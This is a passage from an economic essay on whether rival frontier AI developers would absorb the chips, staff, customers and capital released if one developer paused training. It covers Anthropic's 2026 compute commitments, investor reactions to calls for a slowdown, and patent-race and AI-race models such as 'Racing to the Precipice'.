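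Both numbers are now out of date. In November, Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Part of the increase comes from deals signed after the end of June, which Tom's Hardware counted at about $245 billion in minimum commitments. The total excludes plans to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and over $20 billion with AMD, because those agreements don't set a fixed amount.

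The largest contracts differ a good deal in how easily Anthropic could leave them:

| Supplier | Amount ($bn) | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about 161 | five-year leases | only on a default |
| Google | about 121 | 2033 | only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least 110 | 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
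| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | 2033 | only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to 44.6 | 2033 | only for a serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | about 41.3 | 2034 | partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

Several of these suppliers also compete with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and develop their own. SpaceX, which now develops Musk's Grok models, agreed to rent Anthropic capacity at two sites and was training Grok 5 at one of them, according to a passage from its prospectus that Willison quoted in May. Either side can end that agreement with 90 days' notice.

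OpenAI's commitments were even larger. They totaled $1.4 trillion in December 2025, when the company expected about $20 billion of revenue for the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025).

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that capital on this scale is a bet on speed and prevents the companies from slowing down. The contracts make a long pause very expensive, because a developer that stopped training would still have to pay for most of the chips. Anthropic looks able to afford a short one. Its cash at the end of June was almost twice what falls due in the next 12 months, even before the $107 billion from its share sales, and customers would keep paying for its existing models for at least some of that time. The later payments are harder to meet without growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals by stated amount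 in the October prospectus would cost about $103 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year.

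## If one developer holds back, do rivals take up its money, chips and staff?

A developer that stops training frees up resources its rivals could use. Its chips sit idle, some of its engineers look for other jobs, its investors have money to put elsewhere, and its customers eventually want a better model than it can offer. The effect of its restraint depends on how much of this goes into rivals' training runs.

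Climate economists call this problem leakage, the share of an activity that others take up because one party has given it up. If Europe emits 100 tonnes less carbon dioxide and the rest of the world emits 12 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 12%. For AI, the formula is:

net cut in the field's effort = effort withdrawn × (1 − leakage)

At 100% leakage, rivals add as much effort as the cautious developer gave up, so the field's total effort doesn't change. Leakage can go above 100% if rivals add more than that, and below zero if they respond by doing less. Leakage includes only what rivals do in response to the developer's caution, so if a rival had already planned to double its compute next year, that doubling isn't leakage.

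### A worked example

Suppose one developer has 25% of the compute that frontier developers use to make models more capable. If it stops using that compute and rivals take up 60% of it, the total falls by 10% (25% × 0.4).

Progress slows by less than that, because research has diminishing returns to compute. Gan assumes as a baseline that the pace of research varies with the square root of the compute behind it, so a 10% cut in compute slows research by about 5% (√0.90 ≈ 0.95). If pace were proportional to compute, it would fall by the full 10%.

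| Leakage | Change in the field's effort | Change in pace (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −25% | −13.4% |
| 30% | −17.5% | −9.2% |
| 60% | −10% | −5.1% |
| 90% | −2.5% | −1.3% |
| 120% | +5% | +2.5% |

Even with no leakage to rivals, losing a quarter of the field's compute slows progress by only about an eighth. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a field with 10% less compute reaches any given total just under a month late.

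Gan's equation describes a single laboratory, so applying it to the whole field assumes that developers pool their work, when they actually keep secrets and repeat each other's experiments. Suppose instead that three rivals, each with 25% of the compute, work separately and split the leaked compute equally. Each then has 20% more compute than before and progresses about 9.5% faster.

If 60% leaked in the earlier example, where a leader four months ahead stops for a year, the delay at the end of the year would be about 2.9 months, compared with four months if nothing leaked. If the leader never resumed, after about three and a half years its rivals would pass the point it would have reached by then had it continued. If the developer that stopped was not in the lead, the frontier would speed up immediately, because the leader would gain compute. Leakage of 60% can therefore mean a modest slowdown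 or a modest acceleration, depending on who stops and how much developers learn from each other.

### Carbon leakage

Michael Hoel (1991), in *Global Environmental Problems*, modelled what happens when one country cuts emissions further than its own interest requires. Each country weighs the cost of cutting against the damage it suffers from total world emissions. When one country cuts more, an extra tonne does less damage to every country, so the others cut slightly less, but world emissions still fall. If the countries later negotiate a treaty, however, the early cut can weaken the bargaining position of the country that made it, and world emissions may end up higher than if that country had waited.

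Most estimates of carbon leakage are fairly low. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Christoph Böhringer, Edward Balistreri and Thomas Rutherford, 2012) compared twelve models of the world economy and found leakage of 5% to 19%, with an average of 12%. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan, 2019) looked for leakage from Europe's carbon market in trade data and found no evidence of it, though carbon prices were low for much of the period and many factories received their permits free. *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (Mustafa Babiker, 2005) found leakage of up to 130% in a model that assumed heavy industry has economies of scale and buyers don't care which country their goods come from.

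The mechanisms apply quite well to AI. When one party withdraws, an input it used becomes cheaper for the others (fuel in one case, chips in the other), and competitors gain some of its customers. The numbers are a poor guide to AI, because a country with a carbon tax keeps most of its industry and cement is expensive to ship, whereas a software company can switch AI models in an afternoon. Babiker's assumptions look closer to the AI market than the ones behind the 12% average, and some economic models of races in which new firms enter freely also give full replacement. The small number of companies able to do the work points towards less replacement.

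Carbon dioxide also does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the danger from a powerful model depends on who builds it, how carefully and how soon. Even an exact figure for leakage would therefore not show how much the risk had changed.

### Chips

Chip factories take years to build. In the short run supply is nearly fixed, so the price of a chip that one developer doesn't want falls until somebody else takes it. Over a longer period, manufacturers respond to lower prices by making fewer. For a small withdrawal, the standard supply-and-demand result is:

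leakage through the chip market = (s × d) ÷ (e + s × d)

Here *s* is the other buyers' share of demand. When the price falls by 1%, those buyers buy *d*% more and manufacturers supply *e*% less. If supply can't change, *e* is zero and leakage is 100%. If the other buyers make up three-quarters of demand, and *d* and *e* are both 1, leakage is 43%. The other buyers include banks and drug companies, so only part of the leakage goes to frontier developers.

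In May 2026 SpaceX leased a rival frontier developer, Anthropic, the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. SpaceX had moved its own training to a newer site, and its reasons for the lease were unrelated to caution. CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal* reported that Anthropic would get the capacity within a month, although Musk had publicly attacked the company in February. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters reporting, SpaceX told investors that the agreement, which also covers capacity at the newer site, let it earn money from idle compute. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, so a developer that left as much capacity unused would be turning down about $15 billion a year.

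At first, these chips did little directly for Anthropic's research. Colossus 1 combines different types of processor, which makes it poorly suited to training a large model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. Anthropic used it mainly to serve customers who had been hitting usage limits. But Anthropic's prospectus, which Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and chips that take over customers' requests can free better chips for research.

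By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. A developer that falls behind has a strong reason to supply its rivals, and if it does, they get the use of nearly all its chips.

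A cautious developer with enough money can keep rivals from getting its chips. It can use them for safety research or existing customers, or leave them switched off. Anthropic's long contracts would leave it with most of its chips in any case. If it ended its agreement with SpaceX, though, SpaceX could train its own models on the returned capacity or rent it to Google.

If a developer keeps its chips, they will also be less useful to rivals later, because chips lose value quickly. But not all chips can easily be switched to other work. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its needs change, it may be left with leased infrastructure that doesn't suit its new needs.

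### Staff

California, where several frontier developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a rival can hire a cautious developer's engineers within weeks. Employees can also leave as a group. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was reinstated within days. A board that ordered a long halt to training could face the same threat, although the OpenAI dispute wasn't openly about slowing down.

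In one respect, losing an engineer to a rival undermines a developer's caution more than losing a chip does, because the engineer brings unpublished methods that both companies can then use, while a chip can only be in one place. A few departures could therefore help rivals more than the engineers' labor alone would.

However, people who joined a company because it was careful are probably the least willing to move to a careless one. Coxon, for example, objected to the race itself. Employees who left would also lose any shares they had not yet earned, and the company would keep the AI models that now do much of the engineering.

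Leakage can even be negative if the developer gives its staff other work. In *Negative Leakage* (2014), Kathy Baylis, Don Fullerton and Daniel Karney showed how this can happen with pollution. A firm that pollutes less may need more workers and equipment to make the same goods, which leaves fewer for other polluters. Similarly, a developer that moved its researchers to safety work and kept hiring would make it harder for rivals to find people. It would have to pay very well, since rivals could raise their own offers.

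### Customers

Customers would probably react more slowly, because a developer that stops training can still sell the models it has. Analysts made this point in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), and one of them, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected a pause in new development not to slow growth much. That seems right for a pause of a few months, but after a year customers would be comparing an old model with several much better ones.

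Customers do switch between AI developers. In the spring of 2026, Claude was gaining app installations at ChatGPT's expense, according to StartupCafe's Romanian report *Investitorii se „înghesuie” să cumpere acțiuni secundare în Anthropic*. But if one developer held back, not all of the revenue it lost would go to another frontier developer. Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) names the cheaper Chinese models Kimi K3, Qwen and DeepSeek as growing competition for OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers who switch to those models pay companies that are some way behind.

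New customers can slow a rival's research at first. If the rival has no spare chips, it has to either take some from research to serve them or turn them away. After that, the revenue helps its research a great deal. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while the compute that served its paying customers cost at most about $2.4 billion in the whole first half of the year. A rival with similar costs would spend at most about 21 cents on compute to serve customers for each dollar of revenue it won, and most of the rest could pay for research. Over a pause of several years, customers may therefore account for more leakage than investors do.

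### Money

Most investors can put their money outside AI, so a dollar that one developer turns down won't necessarily go to a rival. A pension fund that would have bought the developer's shares might buy a rival's, or a bank's, or government bonds that pay 5%. A cloud company that spends less on data centres can pay down debt or buy back its own shares. The claim that the money would simply move to a rival assumes that investors have set aside a fixed sum for frontier AI and will spend it whatever happens. This is partly true of some money, since a venture fund raised to invest in AI can't put the money into other industries.

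Investors do move between developers. In the spring of 2026, about half a dozen institutions tried to sell $600 million of OpenAI shares through the trading platform Next Round Capital, and found no buyers among its hundreds of institutional investors. Buyers told the platform they had $2 billion ready for Anthropic. According to Gestión's Spanish-language report *Acciones de OpenAI pierden atractivo frente a las de su mayor rival*, they preferred Anthropic because its valuation was less than half of OpenAI's, it was doing better with corporate customers, and it planned to spend far less on infrastructure. Their preference for the company that was spending less doesn't fit the premise that capital goes to whichever developer moves fastest. Trading existing shares also gave neither company any cash. In the same week, OpenAI announced its largest funding round, of $122 billion.

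Research on divestment helps to estimate how much rivals gain when one developer stops raising money. Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modelled a market in which some investors refuse to hold shares in polluting companies. The remaining investors must hold more of these shares and bear more risk, so they demand a higher return, which raises the polluters' cost of capital. A polluter cleans up if doing so costs less than paying that higher return. With realistic numbers, companies cleaned up only when the boycotting investors controlled more than 20% of all funds, at least twice the share that green investors then held.

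Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021) found an even smaller effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. The change in a company's cost of capital depends on how much money the objecting investors control, how large the targeted companies are in the market, and how closely their shares move with other shares. If other shares are good substitutes, ordinary investors need little extra return to buy what the objectors sell. They estimated that the actual effect is far too small to change companies' investment plans. To move the cost of capital by one percentage point, the objectors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth.

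This result, usually cited to show that boycotts achieve little, also weakens the claim that capital makes a developer replaceable. If removing a large amount of money from a company barely raises its cost of capital, then money released by a cautious developer should barely lower the cost for its rivals, because it spreads over the whole market. Rivals would still expand if they expected to profit from the missing developer's customers, but they could have raised money for a profitable project anyway.

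The comparison is limited because a developer that holds back stops the activity itself, so it is more like an oil company that leaves oil in the ground than a university that sells its oil shares. AI funding is also far more concentrated than the stock market in these models. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, has put nearly $65 billion into OpenAI alone, and few investors could do the same for another company. Money released by one developer may matter more when capital is tight, as in November 2026, when high interest rates made it harder to borrow for data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks surge and recover half of last week’s plunge* (2026).

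### How investors reacted in September 2026

Investment in AI also depends on how much progress investors expect, so one developer's decision to hold back could shrink total investment. In the worked example, rivals take up 15 of the 25 points of effort that the developer withdrew. If the news also led investors to cut funding for the rest of the field, so that its 75 points of effort shrank by 4%, or 3 points, net leakage would fall from 60% to 48%. If the rest of the field shrank by 20%, net leakage would be zero.

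Events in September 2026 partly tested this. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and Altman and Musk agreed. Altman added that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. On Monday, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13.2%, according to *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They closed down 10.7%, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*, though the 14% in that headline doesn't match the trading range in the article. An index of American chip companies fell about 6%, and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix fell 6.3%.

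The fall in chip shares counts against the idea of a fixed pool. If other companies spent whatever the cautious ones didn't, they would buy much the same chips, and chipmakers would lose little. Investors seem to have expected less spending in total. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had risen 1.4% to 2% by late morning in New York. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained that if progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they had. International Business Times Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* reported that the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday also rose. They may have more time to adapt if AI improves more slowly.

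These prices can't measure the leakage from one company's decision, because investors were reacting to a call for a joint slowdown. Dan Baker of the research firm Morningstar thought SoftBank's fall probably reflected the chance that regulators would slow AI, according to ABC News' *Asian shares mixed, SoftBank shares plunge after calls to slow AI industry* (2026). OpenAI's public listing had also just moved further into the future, which was a separate reason for SoftBank's shares to fall. Oil was above $108 a barrel that day, and investors expected interest rates to rise.

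Dan Ives wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and he pointed out that China was not slowing. Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised $5 billion that same weekend. A sale of that size takes longer than a weekend to arrange, so the call to slow down can't have caused it, but it shows that a developer outside any Western slowdown could raise a lot of money.

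After the warnings, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost more than $600 billion of value in two days, but by the end of the following week it had gained $3 trillion from its low. The Business Times' *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* attributes the recovery to excitement about Muse, Meta's new personal assistant. One popular product had more than reversed the warnings' effect on the market, much as ChatGPT once drew money into a shrinking market. The warnings had also changed little in practice. Luria noted that no company had announced a halt to training, and said that until companies did so, they weren't slowing down.

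The September fall was not unusual for that autumn. On 20 November, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 16.6% amid worries about the returns on AI investment, according to NDTV Profit's *SoftBank's 16% Rout Puts Its $64.6 Billion OpenAI Bet Under The Scanner*. Three days later, Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% because its chief executive had returned. The September fall is reasonable evidence that investors value AI companies on expected progress, but weak evidence of how much less they would invest if one developer actually stopped.

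### Does committed capital rule out slowing down?

In another version of the argument about money, Rosenbacke and colleagues claim that committed capital prevents the companies from slowing down. They also write that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Saying the world would be no safer amounts to claiming 100% leakage, and they offer no estimate to support this.

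Money a company has already spent, or must spend in any case, is not in itself a reason to train another model. If Anthropic has to pay for its chips whether it trains or not, the payment doesn't make training more attractive than using the chips for customers or safety research. The revenue a new model would bring does matter. If a developer needs that revenue to pay its later bills, slowing down could bankrupt it, and its lenders and shareholders will press it to keep going.

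Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the bank Swissquote noted in the Reuters report that leases, debts and power contracts must still be paid for even if demand grows more slowly. Like Anthropic's contracts, these commitments are a much bigger obstacle to a long pause than to a short one. Luria pointed out that the cloud companies could instead finish what they are building and not start more.

Deutsche Bank's analysts, also cited in the Reuters report, found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals pressed ahead. Their view, like Gao's remark about the employees' statement, is about whether companies would be willing to step back.

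Shareholders who lose faith in a cautious developer can sell their shares, but the developer keeps the cash it raised from them and the chips it has under contract. Rivals can compete only for the money it hasn't raised yet, so capital can be locked in and also flow to rivals only if these are different sums. Leakage of capital should therefore be low in the first months of a pause and increase as new funding rounds come due. While SoftBank's shares were falling in September, it secured an $11.87 billion loan to invest in OpenAI, nearly $2 billion more than it had aimed for (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). Once OpenAI had that money, training less would not have passed it on to Anthropic or Meta.

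## What do economic models of research races predict when one firm slows down?

Rivals will take up the chips, staff and money that a cautious developer releases only if they gain by doing more research. Since the late 1970s, economists have studied when firms gain from doing more research, using models of patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to make it wins the prize.

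### The basic race

In the simplest version, nobody knows when the invention will come. By spending more on research, a firm buys a higher hazard, which is its chance per year of making the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. If hazards are constant, they add up across firms:

expected years until discovery = 1 ÷ (sum of all firms' hazards)

Suppose three firms each have a hazard of 0.2 a year. Their combined hazard is 0.6, so the expected wait until one succeeds is 1.67 years. If one firm stops and the others continue as before, the combined hazard falls to 0.4 and the expected wait rises to 2.5 years, a delay of ten months. If the two remaining firms each raise their hazard to 0.3, the combined hazard returns to 0.6 and the third firm's stopping causes no delay.

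Fully replacing a firm's research is expensive when research has diminishing returns. Suppose three firms each have a hazard rate of discovery of 0.2, costs rise with the square of that rate, and one firm stops. To make up the loss, the other two must each raise their rate to 0.3, which takes 2.25 times their previous spending. Their combined increase is two and a half times what the third firm used to spend. Plentiful capital makes this possible, but the remaining firms will only do it if it is profitable.

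### Why the models disagree about rivals

Research efforts are strategic substitutes if a firm does more when its rival does less, and complements if it does less when its rival does less. Two early models that differ in a single assumption give opposite answers. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for all its research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation with the same title, assumed that firms mostly pay as they go, until somebody wins. Leaving out fixed costs, a firm's expected profit in the two models is roughly:

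Loury: V × h ÷ (h + a + r) − x

Lee and Wilde: (V × h − x) ÷ (h + a + r)

Here V is the prize, h the firm's own hazard, a its rivals' combined hazard and r the interest rate. The firm's spending, x, is a lump sum in Loury's model and a yearly rate in Lee and Wilde's.

In Loury's model, a rival's departure makes each dollar of research more likely to win the prize, so the remaining firms invest more. In Lee and Wilde's model, a departure also makes finishing less urgent, because the remaining firms are less likely to be beaten. They therefore save money by working more slowly.

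The example of three firms shows how much this matters. Assume an interest rate of 5% and costs that rise with the square of the hazard, scaled so that three firms would each choose 0.2. After one leaves, the models predict a new equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs:

| Response of the two remaining firms | Hazard of each | Expected wait (years) | Leakage |
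|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 0.300 | 1.67 | 100% |
| Loury | 0.216 | 2.32 | 15% |
| No reaction | 0.200 | 2.50 | 0% |
| Lee and Wilde | 0.176 | 2.84 | −24% |

With these numbers, one firm's departure delays the discovery in both models. In Lee and Wilde's model, the rivals' response adds to the delay. Loury proved that discovery comes later with fewer firms, given a mild condition on how strongly firms react to each other.

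His result about substitutes also has an exception. A firm does less research when a rival does less if its own hazard is greater than the sum of the interest rate and all its rivals' hazards. This can't happen among identical firms, but it could if one developer were far more productive than the rest.

Frontier developers resemble both models. Their long contracts for compute are closer to the upfront payment in Loury's model, while salaries and short-term rentals are closer to the running costs in Lee and Wilde's. Neither model accounts for an unexpected slowdown, because firms in both choose their research effort once and for all, as Vickers (1985) points out in *Patent Races and Market Structure*. The table therefore compares a race among three firms with a race between two, and does not show how quickly rivals would adjust if a developer stopped halfway.

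Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, found a more general condition, using a model in which two firms pay for research as the race proceeds and the loser may earn something by imitating the winner. The firms' efforts are complements if the loser's payoff is smaller than the value of still being in the race, and substitutes if it is larger. In the first case, a firm is worse off if its rival wins, so it speeds up when its rival does. In the second, it is better off if its rival wins, because it can then copy the result, so it slows down when its rival speeds up.

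In one of Doraszelski's numerical examples, the winner gets 0.23 and the loser gets nothing. Each firm chooses a hazard rate of success of 0.167 per year, and the expected wait for the invention is three years. In another example, the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, so both firms get 0.23. Each firm then relies on the other to do the work and chooses a hazard rate of only 0.073, which makes the expected wait about seven years.

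If one of the two firms stops, the other, with the same costs and a prize of 0.23, chooses a hazard of about 0.11 in either example, for an expected wait of nine years. That means it cuts its effort by a third in the example where the winner takes everything, but raises it by half in the one where copying is free.

In Doraszelski's model, a rival that expects the winner to take everything eases off when another firm pauses, because it was hurrying mainly for fear of losing. People who think the first company to build a very powerful AI system will take everything usually expect the opposite, that rivals will rush forward if one company pauses. The firms that increase their effort in the model are those that had planned to copy. In AI these would be the developers that build on others' published methods and open models, and they are mostly some way behind.

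### Free entry

So far the number of firms has been fixed. If any firm can join, new ones enter until the next would expect to lose money, so the number of firms depends on the size of the prize and the cost of competing for it. When one leaves, another can expect to profit by entering, and takes its place. This is the formal version of the argument that capital will always fund a substitute.

In Loury's version of the earlier example, with a prize of $100 billion, each firm expects to make $14.4 billion after research costs if there are four firms, $20.1 billion if there are three and $32.4 billion if there are two. If joining the race costs $17 billion, three firms will join. When one of them leaves, a newcomer joins because it can expect to make $20.1 billion, which is more than the cost of joining, and the expected wait returns to 1.67 years.

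But suppose the cost of joining has risen to $25 billion since the original three firms joined. The two remaining firms have already paid and carry on, but no newcomer will pay $25 billion for an expected $20.1 billion, so the vacancy stays open and the expected wait is 2.32 years. The argument therefore holds only if entry is cheap, relative to the prize, for the next firm that would join, regardless of what the existing firms paid.

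Both the cost of entering frontier AI and the potential payoff have grown since 2022. Tens of billions of dollars for a place at the frontier might look cheap next to Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the small number of frontier developers suggests that something other than money keeps newcomers out. High valuations don't prove this, because free entry only removes the profit that firms expect before they start, and the firms that end up ahead can still be very valuable.

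A newcomer in these models also starts with the same hazard rate, or chance of success at any given moment, as everyone else. A real newcomer would need time to catch up, and until it did, the field would move more slowly even with free entry.

### When one firm is ahead

In Loury's and Lee and Wilde's models, no firm can be ahead, because a firm's chance of success depends on its current effort and not on what it has already learned. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) therefore argued in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that these models don't really describe races. In their own model, a firm's chance of success at any moment grows with its experience, and the prize is large enough for one firm to profit but too small for two.

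A tiny head start then decides the contest. If both firms keep going, the one that started earlier will be the first to gain enough experience to continue profitably even against its rival. After that it will never quit, so the later firm will have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the later one drops out at once.

The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might overtake the leader. It can do so if research has several stages, since luck in an early stage can put it in front. It can also do so if firms learn about each other's work only after a delay, because it can then catch up before the leader responds. As the delay approaches zero, the follower again gives up. Frontier developers keep their best models private for a time, which by this reasoning encourages companies behind them to keep trying.

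If the leader's presence discourages its followers, its departure gives them a reason to return. The response could be large, since a firm that had given up would start working at full speed, but it would start from behind.

In several of these models, firms compete hardest when they are close together. In one of Vickers's models, which resembles a tug-of-war, both firms' efforts drop sharply once one of them has a lead. In Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. Harris and Vickers got similar results in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987).

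The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on which firm slows down. If the leader pauses until its rival catches up, the two will race harder than before, and the leader may regret the pause once it resumes. If the follower slows down, the gap widens and both firms have less reason to hurry. The earlier models, which treat all firms as alike, do not capture this difference.

Laboratory experiments only partly support these predictions. In Kassab and Xie's experiment (2025), tied players invested most and followers least, with leaders in between, as the theory implies. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that a widening gap did not bring the race close to monopoly.

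### Racing by cutting safety

In models of patent races, firms choose only how much to spend. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, lets teams gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

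A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the best is ahead of the next by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing just under s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it lets the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ ÷ e, and at any higher level of safety the runner-up would overtake. So the leader chooses:

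safety of the winner = Δ ÷ e, or 1 if Δ is at least e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the risk rises to 80%. If the lead grows to 0.5 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that an agreement to donate part of the winnings works like reducing enmity, since the teams have less to fight over.

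Adding teams narrows the gaps between them, which makes the race more dangerous. When e and μ both equal 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. But when teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

In the version of the model where everything is known, one team's withdrawal lowers the risk on average, but the benefit depends on which team leaves. Suppose there are three teams and the risk is 75%. The winner's safety depends only on the gap between the top two teams, so nothing changes if the weakest team leaves. If the runner-up leaves, the leader's average lead doubles and the risk falls to 50%. If the leader leaves, the old runner-up's lead over the third team is, on average, as large as the old leader's lead was, so the risk stays at 75%. The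 model doesn't include calendar time, so it leaves out any time gained from having a less capable team in front.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that discover they are close in capability have a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

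This result depends on the assumption that even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) made the outcome partly a matter of luck. In their model, public information often reduced the danger, because teams that learned they were far apart competed less. The race became riskier when losing teams' systems could also cause harm, because the losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions.

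### If one team commits to full safety

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a team that binds itself to complete safety whatever its rivals do, but their assumptions determine what would happen. Suppose there are two teams and the leader fixes its safety at 1. The other team can win by choosing a safety level just under 1 − Δ. It would then get about 1 − Δ, compared with 1 − e if it lets the leader win. It therefore overtakes whenever the lead is smaller than the enmity, and the risk of disaster is about Δ. With enmity of 0.5:

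| Leader's lead | Risk if both teams compete | Risk if the leader commits | Winner after the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | about 10% | rival |
| 0.2 | 60% | about 20% | rival |
| 0.4 | 20% | about 40% | rival |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | leader |

When the lead is small, the leader's commitment makes it lose the race but makes the outcome far safer, because the rival no longer needs to cut many corners to win. When the lead is 0.4, the commitment increases the risk, because the leader could have won with fairly good precautions, and the rival that wins instead has to take more risk. For two teams, the commitment lowers the risk only if the lead is below e ÷ (1 + e), which is one third here.

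The leader may even prefer to lose this way. With a lead of 0.1, it expects a payoff of 0.2 if it competes and 0.45 if it commits and a much safer rival wins. But the commitment has to be binding. Once the rival has chosen a safety level just under 0.9, the leader could win by lowering its own safety very slightly. The rival would then cut its safety further, and the two would end up back at an 80% risk. At the highest enmity, the leader would never commit, because a rival's success would be worth nothing to it.

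A third team can reverse the benefit. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, which is 0.1 ahead of the third team. Without a commitment, the risk is 60%. If the leader commits to full safety, the other two still race each other, and because the gap between them is smaller, the winner's safety is only 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. In this model, the worry that a careful team's restraint lets a reckless team win is justified when at least two other teams are close together, but often wrong when there is only one other team.

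### Firms that copy what works

The models so far assume that firms calculate their best response. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assumed instead that developers imitate whoever is doing well, and simulated how behaviour spreads through a population of 100. Some developers always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Safe developers pay a cost and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe ones move faster, at speed s, but may suffer a setback that destroys their gains. (In this model s stands for speed.)

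If the final prize is close and much more valuable than the income along the way, the result depends on the probability of a setback, p. A population of unsafe developers reaches the prize s times as fast but keeps it only with probability 1 − p, so everyone is better off if all developers are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the prize, so safety spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

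With a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, taking risks is best for the group and also becomes the norm. Above 0.78, safety is best and becomes the norm. Between them, all would do better by being safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Others don't copy a lone cautious developer in this middle range because they see it losing.

The dilemma arises only in a short race. When the prize is very distant, income earned during the race matters more, and safe developers can do well even at a setback probability of 0.6. Han and colleagues worried that regulation might in that case suppress risks worth taking.

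The outcome also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the same game on networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, and they suggest that influencing a well-connected minority could change the behaviour of the whole population. Behaviour barely changed on a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbours.

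A prominent developer's caution might therefore have more effect than an obscure one's. But a model in which 100 or more players gradually imitate one another is a strange way to describe about five frontier developers that each have a strategy department and watch the others closely.

### An experiment with people

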